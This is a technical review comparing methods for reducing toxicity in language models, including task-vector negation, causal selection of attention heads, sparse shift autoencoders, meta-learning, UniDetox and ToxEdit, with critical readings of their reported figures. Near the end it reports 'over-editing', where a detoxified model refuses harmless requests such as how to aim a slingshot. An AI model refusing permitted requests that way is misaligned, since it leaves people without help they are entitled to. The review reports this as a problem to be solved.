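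On LLaMA2-7B, plain negation reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark only from 79.1 to 73.1, while the average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting the unique part reduced toxicity to 32.1 and left the average at 34.2. The toxic vector came from fine-tuning on ToxiGen itself, so it was well suited to that test. The choice of comparison models also matters, since the edit harmed the control tasks most when the comparison included only two task vectors. An ability counts as general here only if the available models share it, so one that none of them used, such as recognising an insult, could remain in the part that Damirchi and colleagues subtract.

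### When negation provably works

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from DeStein's, proves when subtracting one task's vector preserves a model's performance on another task. The proof covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head that answers yes-or-no questions. Each task has a pattern that determines the answer, and α is the cosine between two tasks' patterns. The method adds the first task's vector and λ times the second's to the model's weights, with the aim of making the model do well on the first task and badly on the second.

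- If the tasks are irrelevant to each other (α = 0), any λ of zero or less works, though the error on the first task can grow with the size of λ.
- If they are contradictory (α < 0), so that getting better at one makes a model worse at the other, negative values of λ within a certain range work.
- If they are aligned (α > 0), the theorem offers no negative λ that works. When α is not too large, it allows only a λ between zero and a small positive number, so the best one can do is to leave the second vector out or add very little of it.

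Li, Zhang and colleagues checked this with coloured digits, where a model had to tell odd numbers from even ones and colour could help. For irrelevant tasks, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, on the unwanted task and stayed at 95% on the other. For aligned tasks, the best λ was zero and accuracy on the unwanted task was still 90.5%. For contradictory tasks, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 5%, which isn't forgetting, because reversing the model's answers would make them right 95% of the time.

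The theorem applies less directly to detoxification than its title suggests, because the proof starts from random weights. The model has no skill at the unwanted task to begin with, so even λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning. Detoxification, by contrast, has to remove something the model learned before anyone computed a task vector.

Their experiment with novels is closer to that situation. They trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three books and then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book, by 35% for the second Harry Potter book and by 15% even for *Pride and Prejudice*, the least related book.

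*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task vector barely affects other tasks if the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image datasets are usually nearly orthogonal, except when the tasks resemble each other. But *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning on the data to be forgotten does nothing to guarantee that other inputs are unaffected.

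*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of robot control, found the same weakness in practice. Negation suppressed the unwanted skill, but only two of five pairs of skills had a negation strength that also spared the other skill.

### Do toxicity and fluent writing meet the condition?

Toxic comments are mostly written in ordinary English, so training a model to write them should also train it to write English. By this argument, the weight changes that increase toxicity also increase fluency, and subtracting them should reduce both.

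The measurements are less clear-cut. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on toxic comments lowered its perplexity slightly, from 12.52 to 12.42, which fits weak alignment. If the effect were proportional, subtracting 0.6 of the vector would have raised perplexity by about 0.06. It rose by 4.13, so most of the increase can't come from removing fluency the model learned from the comments. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning on toxic comments keeps the model fluent because the comments are readable, while no training keeps it fluent after the vector is subtracted. On GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose a little after both fine-tuning and subtraction, so toxicity and fluency look almost unrelated in that model.

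Fluency on neutral text may therefore come close enough to meeting the condition when the subtraction is moderate. Abilities nearer to toxicity, such as recognising an insult or writing a convincing villain, probably don't. They may be as closely related to toxicity as the second Harry Potter book is to the first. None of these toxicity experiments measured them. Correlated attributes cause the same difficulty for edits to activations.

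*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the role of such overlap more directly. Earlier studies changed the data or the unlearning algorithm, while this one kept both fixed and varied how much the model's representations of the wanted and unwanted material overlapped. More overlap led to more collateral damage. The researchers had to alter the training procedure to vary the overlap, and they acknowledge that this may have changed other properties of the models.

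### Comparisons with activation steering

Weight edits also involve a trade-off between control and quality. Xu, Wu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA modules and direct changes to one layer's weights on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each question had one answer that showed a target concept and one that showed its opposite. They defined "preference" as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and based "utility" on the total probability of both. For all three methods, preference changed steadily at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The concepts included power-seeking but not toxicity.

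In practice, weight edits often look much stronger than steering methods. In *First-Order Steering*, adding task vectors produced the target style 78.2% of the time, against 30.3% for the best of the older steering methods. The styles were bullet points, elaborate analogies and archaic language. The comparison is uneven because the task vectors changed every layer and the steering methods changed only one.

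A fairer test in the same paper turns the weight change into a steering vector. The vector is the rate at which a layer's activation starts to change as the task vector is added, averaged over many prompts. Applied at one layer, these vectors achieved 42.6%, compared with 27.4% for mean differences. How one finds the vector therefore matters as well as where one applies it, though most of the gain came from one of the three models. On Gemma-4-E2B, the figures were 31.8% and 26.2%.

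Damirchi and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA2-7B includes Safe Activation, which appears to be an activation-editing method. It reduced ToxiGen toxicity only to 71.9, while their own weight edit reduced it to 32.1. Both methods averaged 34.2 on the control tests. But they took the Safe Activation result from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves, and one weak baseline is little evidence about activation editing in general.

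Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give a reason to doubt that weights have a built-in advantage. They show that small changes to a feed-forward block's weights have nearly the same effect as small changes to its activations, if the activation edit comes after the block. They then trained activation edits at the end of each layer and came, on average, within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Unlike DeStein's vectors, these edits depend on the input and are trained on the task itself.

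## Causal methods

Li and colleagues recommended causal reasoning as a way to improve on DeStein, without saying what it would involve. Researchers have tried it on single words, attention heads and whole sets of concepts. A causal method estimates what would change if a component were different, whereas a linear probe measures only what information an activation contains. An attention head can carry a clear signal of toxicity that no later layer uses, in which case steering that head would not make the output less toxic.

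### Heads that carry a signal without controlling it

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (*COMPASS*, 2026) tried to improve models' mathematics by steering heads towards their average activation on problems the models had answered correctly. Activations in most heads partly predicted whether an answer would be right. But steering the heads whose probes predicted this most accurately lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one test from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. The researchers then chose heads by estimating how much steering each one would promote the tokens that usually begin a correct answer. Steering a few of those heads raised accuracy on school-level word problems by 16 points on average.

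Probe accuracy can also fail to distinguish between heads. On an instruction-following task in *RealControlBench* (2026), probes on 650 heads classified every validation example correctly. Inference-time intervention steers only 48 heads, so the choice among the 650 was arbitrary, and the steered model scored 0.0%.

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *LocUS*, found a similar problem with toxicity. Steering heads chosen by a probe reduced toxicity from 0.237 to 0.102 on Mistral-7B but increased it from 0.241 to 0.332 on a DeepSeek model and from 0.132 to 0.145 on Llama-8B. Adding a mean difference at every layer, with no selection, reduced toxicity by at least 75% on all three. DeStein edits every head, so it can't fail in this particular way.

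### The causal effect of a word

The simplest causal test is to replace one word and score the sentence again. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, use this to compute a word's average treatment effect:

ATE(t) = average over sentences s containing t of [f(s) − average f(s′)]

Here f is a classifier's toxicity score, and s′ is the same sentence with the word t replaced by a likely alternative. BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, supplies the alternatives. In the paper's example, a sentence calling a gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing "stupid" with words such as "smart" lowers the average score to 0.05, so the word's effect is 0.87. Replacing the name of the gender lowers it only to 0.88, an effect of 0.04. A method that counts which words occur in toxic sentences would attribute much more toxicity to the gender's name, because insults often mention it.

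Madhavan and colleagues score a sentence by adding up the effects of its words or taking the largest, then fine-tune a language model to write text with low scores. They report less toxicity than with earlier methods, especially after non-toxic prompts. In *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) argue that this protects the groups that toxic text often mentions.

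This protection depends on the classifier. If the classifier raises the score of any sentence that mentions a group, replacing the group's name lowers the score, and the method still treats the name as a cause of toxicity. In Madhavan and colleagues' results, "women" still has an effect of 0.11 on the hate score. BERT is also a doubtful source of replacement words. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that it guesses the missing word correctly about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. Adding up word effects also can't capture contempt expressed without rude words.

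### Necessity and sufficiency

An effect of this kind combines necessity and sufficiency, and a word can have one without the other. Balkır and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I hate women". The word "women" is necessary for a verdict of hate speech, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, extend the definitions of these properties by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to the features inside a model. Applied to an attention head that is either "on" or "off", they are:

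- The probability of necessity is the chance that a toxic text written with the head on would have been non-toxic with it off.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a non-toxic text written with the head off would have been toxic with it on.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance, over all prompts, that the text would be toxic with the head on and non-toxic with it off.

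The table shows an invented example with 100 prompts. The last two columns show how often the head is on or off without intervention.

| Kind of prompt | Text with head on | Text with head off | Head normally on | Head normally off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head causes toxicity | toxic | non-toxic | 20 | 10 |
| Toxic either way | toxic | toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Non-toxic either way | non-toxic | non-toxic | 15 | 30 |
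| Head prevents toxicity | non-toxic | toxic | 5 | 0 |

Without intervention, the head is on and the text is toxic for 30 prompts, and the head is off and the text is non-toxic for 40. Turning the head off would have prevented the toxicity for 20 of the 30 toxic prompts, so the probability of necessity is 20/30 ≈ 0.67. Turning the head on would have made the text toxic for 10 of the 40 non-toxic prompts, so the probability of sufficiency is 10/40 = 0.25. The joint probability of necessity and sufficiency is 30/100 = 0.30, which equals the weighted sum 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.25.

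Without intervention, the model would produce toxic text for 60% of the prompts with the head on and 20% of those with it off, a difference of 0.40. Forcing the head on for every prompt would make 50% of the texts toxic, and forcing it off would make 25% toxic, a difference of 0.25. The observed difference is larger because the head tends to be on for provocative prompts, which lead to toxic text more often anyway. Provocation is a confounder, a factor that influences both the head's state and the toxicity of the text.

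Wang and Jordan prove that the difference under forcing is a lower bound on the joint probability. In the example, the difference is less than the joint probability of 0.30 because it subtracts the five prompts for which the head prevents toxicity.

### How CausalDetox ranks and steers heads

Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) use this bound in CausalDetox to choose which heads to steer. The method has four steps:

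1. Run labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and record every head's activation.
2. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the activations of all the heads together. Its 32-number summary c of each text stands for shared context such as topic and style, which could act as confounders.
3. For each head, fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's activation and c, and use it to compute the head's score.
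4. Steer the heads with the highest scores, typically 36 of the 1,024 in LLaMA-3-8B.

The score is simpler than its name suggests. For each text, let s be the head's contribution to the predicted label and t the contribution of the context, both measured from their averages. If σ² is the variance of the prediction error, the score is

(1/2σ²) Σ (s² + 2st)

Since s² + 2st = (s + t)² − t², the score measures how much more the predictions vary when the head's contribution is added to the context's.

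The steering follows inference-time intervention. It scales each chosen head's mean difference by the spread of the head's activations in that direction and by a strength setting, usually 5.

Wang and colleagues also tried computing a separate vector for each input. They averaged the activation differences of the k training pairs most similar to the prompt, giving more weight to the closest, and then mixed in a share λ of the global vector for stability. This could suit toxicity, because a threat may need a different correction from a slur.

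### Results on toxicity and fluency

The main comparison covers four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on ToxiGen, Implicit Hate and ParaDetox. The first two datasets are the halves of PARATOX, the team's machine-written collection. The table shows some of the average Detoxify scores, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model and test set | Untreated | Probe-chosen heads | Causally chosen heads |
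|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ToxiGen | 0.250 (13.0) | 0.208 (19.4) | 0.183 (13.0) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Implicit Hate | 0.299 (16.4) | 0.236 (17.5) | 0.214 (17.0) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ParaDetox | 0.475 (13.0) | 0.379 (15.0) | 0.364 (13.4) |
| Qwen-7B, ParaDetox | 0.456 (12.2) | 0.435 (12.9) | 0.381 (12.9) |

The headline gain over probe-chosen heads, 5.34 points on a scale of 100, comes from Qwen-7B on ParaDetox. The average gain across all twelve combinations of model and test set is 2.5 points. In six of the twelve, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the probe-chosen heads' score. But the causally chosen heads gave lower toxicity in all twelve, which would be unlikely if the two rankings were equally good.

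The input-specific vector adds little. On ToxiGen with 36 heads, the best setting (k = 256, λ = 0.25) reduced LLaMA's toxicity to 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the global vector, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. Toxicity was higher than with the global vector when 64 or 128 neighbours were used. It was also higher with λ = 0.5, at 0.211, although that setting lies between the two vectors that did better. With 18 heads, the input-specific vector helped at most settings. Both kinds of steering roughly doubled generation time, from 1.35 to 2.7 seconds per input, and finding the neighbours took almost no time.

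Steering more heads can lower toxicity further, but stronger steering makes the text less fluent. With 72 heads instead of 18, LLaMA's toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.386 to 0.323, and perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 14.0. (The paper's text gives a larger fall, from 0.263 to 0.145, but those figures are for Implicit Hate.) Doubling the strength as well cut toxicity to 0.011 but raised perplexity to 29.9. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of this output at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.47 for the untreated model. With 18 heads steered at strength 5, Mistral-7B's output became almost unreadable, with a perplexity of 72 and a fluency of 0.30.

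Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At their recommended settings, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.7% on LLaMA and from 46.0% to 40.5% on Vicuna-7B. They conclude that the heads responsible for toxicity are largely separate from those responsible for reasoning. The test can't show that without a comparison with probe-chosen or random heads, because intervening on those might reduce accuracy by the same amount.

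Two raters judged LLaMA's continuations of 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the untreated model, 0.203 with probe-chosen heads and 0.184 with causally chosen ones. The two methods differ by only about one text in 60, and both raters belonged to the research team. The averages also can't be right as described, because none of them is a multiple of 1/120, as any average of two yes-or-no ratings on each of 60 texts must be.

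### What makes the choice causal

CausalDetox defines what it is looking for in causal terms, but it ranks heads using a regression with a control variable, without changing anything in the model. The toxicity label also describes the text the model reads, not the text it writes. Wang and Jordan devised the score for cases where annotators label an image or text, so that features of the input cause the label. A head's activation doesn't cause the label on a training sentence, because the label was fixed before the model read the sentence.

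A language model can process the same prompt twice, once with a head changed and once without, so the counterfactuals needed for the exact probability can in principle be observed. Wang and colleagues justify their indirect estimate by saying that nobody can observe counterfactuals, which is true of patients, who either take a drug or don't. Measuring all 1,024 heads directly would be slow, though, and the effect of a single head may be tiny.

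The bound also requires that the activations determine the shared context, that every value of the chosen features be possible within each context, and that every such value be possible in the data. Wang and Jordan warn that the context can absorb a feature that makes many parts of the input vary together. Toxicity probably does this, since half the training texts are toxic and many heads respond to it. If the autoencoder stores toxicity in c, the score reflects only what a head adds to c. Wang and colleagues disclaim full causal identification of the language model and call the score a selection criterion supported by experiments.

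Their best causal evidence comes from removing the outputs of LLaMA's highest-ranked heads, without any steering, and measuring toxicity on ToxiGen.

| Heads removed | Toxicity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 |

Removing heads is a real intervention, and the results favour the causal ranking. Perplexity also rose less, to 16.1 with 36 heads removed, compared with 30.5 for the probe ranking. But 84% of the toxicity remained, so these heads are far from necessary for toxic text in general, and no experiment tested whether they are sufficient for it. Steering the same number of heads reduced toxicity further than removing them, to 0.183, so the added vector must do more than cancel what the heads normally contribute.

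A comparison using the input-specific vectors also supports choosing heads causally. Toxicity was 0.245 with 36 random heads, 0.204 with heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.173 with heads chosen causally. So it matters which heads are used, though choosing them by probe accuracy gave more than half of the improvement over random heads.

### The vector is still a mean difference

Tallini and colleagues point out that even in well-chosen heads, the mean-difference vector reflects every difference between the two sets of texts, not just toxicity. In PARATOX, the texts also differ in politeness.

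To show that the matching of the pairs matters, Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic texts among the retrieved neighbours, so that each toxic text had the wrong partner. Toxicity returned almost to its original level, 0.248. But their formula for this test defines the vector as a plain average of differences, which shuffling can't change. If the test used the published retrieval method, which weights close neighbours more, shuffling would have some effect. Otherwise the code must have done something the formula doesn't describe.

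Vectors computed from ToxiGen worked about as well on other datasets as vectors computed from those datasets. On Implicit Hate, LLaMA's toxicity was 0.216 with the ToxiGen vector and 0.214 with the dataset's own vector. On ParaDetox, the scores were 0.363 and 0.364. ParaDetox has human rewrites, so the ToxiGen vector can't depend only on quirks of the machine-written pairs. It could still include a general shift towards politeness, which would transfer just as well.

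LocUS restricts the vector as well as the heads. Tallini and colleagues collect words related to toxicity and find the directions in each head that would make the model more likely to output those words. They keep only the part of the mean difference that lies along those directions. Toxicity fell to between 0.020 and 0.026 on the three models, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

On Mistral-7B, they also steered the selected heads with the unrestricted vector. Toxicity was even lower than with the restricted vector (0.003 compared with 0.020), but perplexity was higher (13.0 compared with 8.2). This suggests that the restriction removes some side effects, though perplexity still rose from 9.4 to 14.3 on Llama-8B. The method also depends on a vocabulary of toxic words, as GLOSS does.

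### Does fine-tuning remove toxicity or concentrate it?

Wang and colleagues also train the selected heads' weights to raise the score, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. Raising the score makes the heads' activations better predictors of whether a text is toxic, which is the opposite of what concept erasure does.

The paper describes its result in two incompatible ways. The abstract says that toxic representations are permanently unlearned, while the introduction says that training concentrates them in the selected heads. The objective and the evidence fit the second description. In a two-dimensional plot of one head's activations, toxic and non-toxic texts are further apart after training than before. Such plots can distort distances, but the training was meant to separate the two kinds of text.

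Toxicity in the output fell from 0.250 to 0.220 with 18 trained heads and to 0.231 with 36. It isn't clear why. Heads that distinguish insults better might help later layers avoid them, or any training of this kind might have made the model's output milder. Training the same heads with shuffled labels would help decide between these explanations.

Concentrating the model's information about toxicity in a few heads could still help with a later edit. If training gathered all of it there, researchers could steer or erase it without disturbing the rest of the model. Fine-tuning 36 heads and then steering them reduced toxicity to 0.169, compared with 0.183 for steering alone, at the same perplexity. But nothing in the training objective reduces the information about toxicity in the other 988 heads. Researchers would have to fit new probes to those heads after training to find out whether the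 information was moved or only copied.

### When concepts can be recovered at all

Causal representation learning studies when data determine the underlying concepts. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector, but they didn't test whether extra constraints such as sparsity could. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove that such constraints can, under certain assumptions.

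A sparse shift autoencoder can learn from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, as long as some concepts stay the same, so it doesn't need parallel pairs. It takes the difference between the two texts' activations, converts it into a list of concept changes, and rebuilds the difference from that list. Training limits the average number of changes per pair. Researchers can use the direction learned for each concept as a steering vector.

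Suppose that lowering toxicity changes the activation along t and raising politeness changes it along p. A third of the pairs differ only in toxicity, a third only in politeness, and a third in both. Described with t and p, the pairs need (1 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33 changes on average. If they are described with t and t + p instead, pairs that differ only in politeness need two changes, because p = (t + p) − t, and the average rises to 1.67. The limit on changes therefore favours the true directions.

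The proof makes four assumptions:

- The model represents concepts linearly, so an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, which means there can't be more of them than the activation has numbers.
- The differences between pairs, taken together, cover every combination of these directions.
- The pairs are diverse enough. For any two varying concepts, some pairs must change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. In the example, if toxicity and politeness always changed by equal amounts in the mixed pairs, the rival description would also need only 1.33 changes.

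Under the first three assumptions, the method recovers the directions only up to an unknown mixture. The sparsity limit and the fourth assumption remove the mixing, so only the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Their main measure is the correlation between learned concepts and known labels, where 1 is perfect. On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, the new method scored 0.90 on Gemma, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe trained on labels and 0.58 for an existing sparse autoencoder. But the probe scored higher than the new method on all four realistic datasets, including refusal (0.90 against 0.62) and sycophancy (1.00 against 0.71). This is partly because the measure gives high scores for predicting the labels, even if the labels are entangled with something else.

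Recovering concepts and steering are also less closely linked than the theory suggests. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions than there were concepts, the correlation with the labels fell substantially, but steering became more accurate. They don't claim that their method is always better than ordinary sparse autoencoders, and they call for larger tests.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) describes another method with identifiability guarantees. In its steering test, the recovered differences for word pairs within one category, such as tense or gender, had an average correlation above 0.86. The words in each pair were meant to differ in a single concept, and the researchers note that such pairs are hard to get right even for single words.

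None of Joshi and colleagues' tests involved toxicity, and DeStein's pairs would not meet their fourth assumption because politeness tends to rise whenever toxicity falls. If both change in every pair by varying amounts, describing each pair in terms of t and p takes two changes, and so does describing it in terms of most mixtures of them. The autoencoder's training would therefore not favor the true directions over those mixtures.

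To separate toxicity from rudeness, researchers would have to add pairs that differ in courtesy but not toxicity, such as a curt and a courteous request for the same document. They would also need pairs that differ in toxicity but not courtesy, such as a polite statement of contempt for a group and an equally polite harmless remark. The pairs could also differ in topic and length, provided that those differences varied independently, and nobody would have to label the pairs in advance. Researchers would still have to test the resulting vectors to find the one that controls toxicity.

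## Meta-learning, knowledge editing and separation during training

Besides causal reasoning, DeStein recommends meta-learning and knowledge guidance. In meta-learning, researchers would train a model, or a tool that edits it, so that an edit learned from some kinds of toxicity also works on others. Knowledge guidance could mean several things, including knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a trained model. Other researchers build the separation into the model during training, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

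### The two loops of meta-learning

Suppose a developer has examples of profanity, threats and contempt for a group. Ordinary training would fit one edit to all of them. Meta-learning holds some back. An inner step edits the model using only the profanity. The developer then checks how the edited model handles threats and whether it still answers ordinary questions. An outer step uses the results to improve the way the inner step makes its edits, and the process repeats with other kinds of toxicity held back. The objective is:

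θ′ = E(θ, A; φ)

minimise over φ the average of T(θ′; B) + μ C(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights, A is the set of toxic examples used in the edit, and E is an editing procedure with adjustable settings φ. T measures the edited model's toxicity on a different kind of toxic text, B. C measures its loss of general capabilities, and μ sets how much that loss counts. In one version, φ is the model's starting weights and E is a gradient descent step, θ′ = φ − η∇T(φ; A), where η is the step size. In another, φ belongs to a separate network that takes the examples as input and outputs the edit, which could be a steering vector.

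For example, suppose the mean difference from profanity pairs is −2 in toxicity and +1 in politeness, and an editor multiplies these numbers by φ₁ and φ₂. The held-out threats have a toxicity of 2, and replies to harmless prompts should stay as polite as before. With μ = 1, the outer loop minimises (2 − 2φ₁)² + φ₂². The best values are φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0, so the editor keeps the toxicity part and drops the politeness part. DeStein has no step that could do this. But the editor drops the politeness part only because the developer chose to measure politeness. If C were a score on a multiple-choice exam, φ₂ could stay at 1 without affecting the objective. With meta-learning, the result would therefore depend less on the quality of the pairs and more on the quality of the tests.

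As of December 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of meta-learned detoxification with steering vectors. The nearest tool is probably MEND, a learned editor from 2022. Its developers trained a network to turn the gradient from a single correction into a weight change that also works for rephrased questions and leaves unrelated answers alone. This is the objective above, applied to facts instead of toxicity. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists MEND among the editors that researchers have adapted for detoxification, but excludes it from its multilingual tests, partly because training MEND's extra network often takes a lot of data in many languages.

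The computation required is another obstacle. To improve the starting weights, the outer step must calculate how a small change in them would alter the edited model, which involves the second derivatives of the loss. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix of these derivatives would have 7 billion rows and columns. Researchers never write this matrix out, but working with it indirectly still takes extra memory and time, and many use approximations that ignore it.

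### Speed of adaptation as a sign of the right division

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) give a theoretical reason to expect meta-learning to find a good separation in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They argue that a model whose parts match the true causes should adapt faster when one of those causes changes, so the speed of adaptation can be used to identify the right division.

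One of their examples is rain and umbrellas. A model can store P(rain) and P(umbrella given rain), which follows the causal order, or P(umbrella) and P(rain given umbrella). Both versions fit data from one city equally well. Suppose the climate then changes and rainy days rise from 20% to 60%, while people keep their habits.

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
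| Umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, given umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The causal version has to relearn one number (the first row), while the reversed version has to relearn three (the last three rows). If each variable has N possible values, the versions have to relearn N − 1 and N² − 1 numbers, or 9 and 99 for N = 10. In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10, the causal version typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because both versions can represent the new data.

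Bengio and colleagues turned this into two loops. The inner loop updates each version's probabilities as new examples arrive. The outer loop updates a number γ, where sigmoid(γ) is the current belief that the first variable causes the second. If Δ is the causal version's lead in log-likelihood over a short episode, then γ moves in proportion to

sigmoid(γ + Δ) − sigmoid(γ)

The belief started at 0.5 and reached nearly 1 within 500 episodes. In another experiment, the learner received only two mixtures of the true variables, made by rotating them through an unknown angle, and the outer loop found a rotation that undid the mixing. This is closer to detoxification, where toxicity also has to be separated from other properties, although the learner had to find only one angle.

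The argument assumes that each change affects only one or a few mechanisms, that the model has separate parts for them, and that the parts which didn't change were already well trained. It also matters which mechanism changes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the cause changes, the reversed model's squared distance from its new optimum starts at least K times as large as the causal model's, where K is the number of values per variable. But when the effect changes, the reversed model can start closer and adapt faster. It did so in one set of simulations with K = 20, though the causal model still did better there with an even mix of both kinds of change. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapt only slightly faster than other models built from separate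 parts.

For toxicity, researchers could switch a model's training text from an unmoderated forum to a moderated one, allow only one candidate component to change, and prefer the component that adapts fastest. But moderation also makes a forum more polite, and it changes the topics discussed because some users leave. If politeness always changes along with toxicity, the component that adapts fastest will contain both. The sparse shift autoencoder has the same limitation.

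### UniDetox: a small text that detoxifies other models

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) starts from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one with a similar effect. Distillation also often uses two loops. The inner loop computes how the synthetic text would change a model, and the outer loop improves the text. This requires derivatives with respect to both the text and the weights, which takes a great deal of computation for a language model, and it usually produces lists of numbers that only one type of model can use.

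UniDetox replaces the outer loop with sampling. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic copy. They then generated text x that the original model finds much more likely than the toxic copy does, according to the score

s(x) = log p(x; original) − log p(x; toxic)

They also excluded words to which the original model assigned low probability, because choosing words by the score alone tends to produce incoherent text. They then fine-tuned other models on the resulting text.

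To first order, s(x) ≈ −τ·∇log p(x), where τ is the toxic copy's task vector and the gradient is the direction in which training on x would move the weights. Training on a high-scoring text therefore moves the model away from τ, much as subtracting τ would. Unlike a task vector, the text also works on models of other sizes and designs.

The table shows toxicity probability for prompts about physical and mental disabilities, a subject left out of the hate speech used to make the toxic copy. MMLU accuracy is in brackets. The DExperts version penalises words that a toxic model favours.

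| Model | Untreated | Task arithmetic | DExperts | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 (34.4%) | 0.56 (30.7%) | 0.65 (35.4%) | 0.17 (30.2%) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 (39.3%) | 0.47 (29.9%) | 0.25 (37.9%) | 0.27 (34.0%) |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 (41.7%) | 0.47 (41.0%) | 0.35 (39.7%) | 0.26 (36.3%) |

UniDetox reduced toxicity much more than task arithmetic on all three models. DExperts did slightly better than UniDetox on Falcon-7B, both here and on the subjects covered in training (0.30 against 0.33), although Lu and colleagues write that UniDetox gave the best results on all three models.

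UniDetox considerably weakened general capabilities. On LLaMA2-7B, it removed about a third of the model's margin over random guessing on MMLU, and the share of distinct two-word sequences in the model's output fell from 0.42 to 0.24. The drop in its perplexity from 8.6 to 7.7 probably reflects more repetitive text rather than an improvement. Training at a lower learning rate preserved diversity but hardly detoxified this model, leaving toxicity at 0.45.

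The tuning also favoured UniDetox. Lu and colleagues tuned task arithmetic and DExperts separately for each model, but allowed perplexity to rise no more than 10% above UniDetox's highest value. They set no limit for diversity, where the UniDetox models in the table scored lower than both other methods, or for MMLU accuracy, where the results were mixed.

Fine-tuning OPT-6.7B on ordinary GPT-2 XL text reduced its toxicity on the disability prompts from 0.82 to 0.59, so some of the detoxification did not come from the contrast between the two models. The contrast also changed the text's political leaning as well as its toxicity. A classifier labelled 30% of the distilled text as politically right-leaning, compared with 23% of ordinary GPT-2 XL text, and 45% as left-leaning, compared with 51%. Lu and colleagues present this shift as a welcome correction.

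UniDetox removes the compute-intensive outer loop of meta-learning, but also the check that makes meta-learning attractive, since its sampling never tests the edited model on other kinds of toxicity or on general capabilities. The researchers did part of this check by hand when they chose the settings with the lowest average toxicity across all subjects in a validation set. Those subjects included disabilities, so the later test on disabilities wasn't on an entirely new subject. They did not compare UniDetox with DeStein or any other activation steering method.

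### ToxEdit: changing the model only for toxic inputs

Knowledge editing began as a way to correct single facts, such as the name of a president, without retraining. When developers use it for detoxification, they often teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and it may then refuse harmless ones too. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, a different team from UniDetox's) calls this over-editing. In one example, a model declines to explain how to aim a slingshot better.

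Their method, ToxEdit, makes the edit conditional. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the activation at the last token. The researchers used 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and chose the layer where the classifier did best, usually between layers 10 and 15.
2. Copy the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward block and train only the copy, so that the model answers a harmful prompt with a refusal.
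3. For each new prompt, use the copy if the classifier detects harm and the original matrix if it doesn't.

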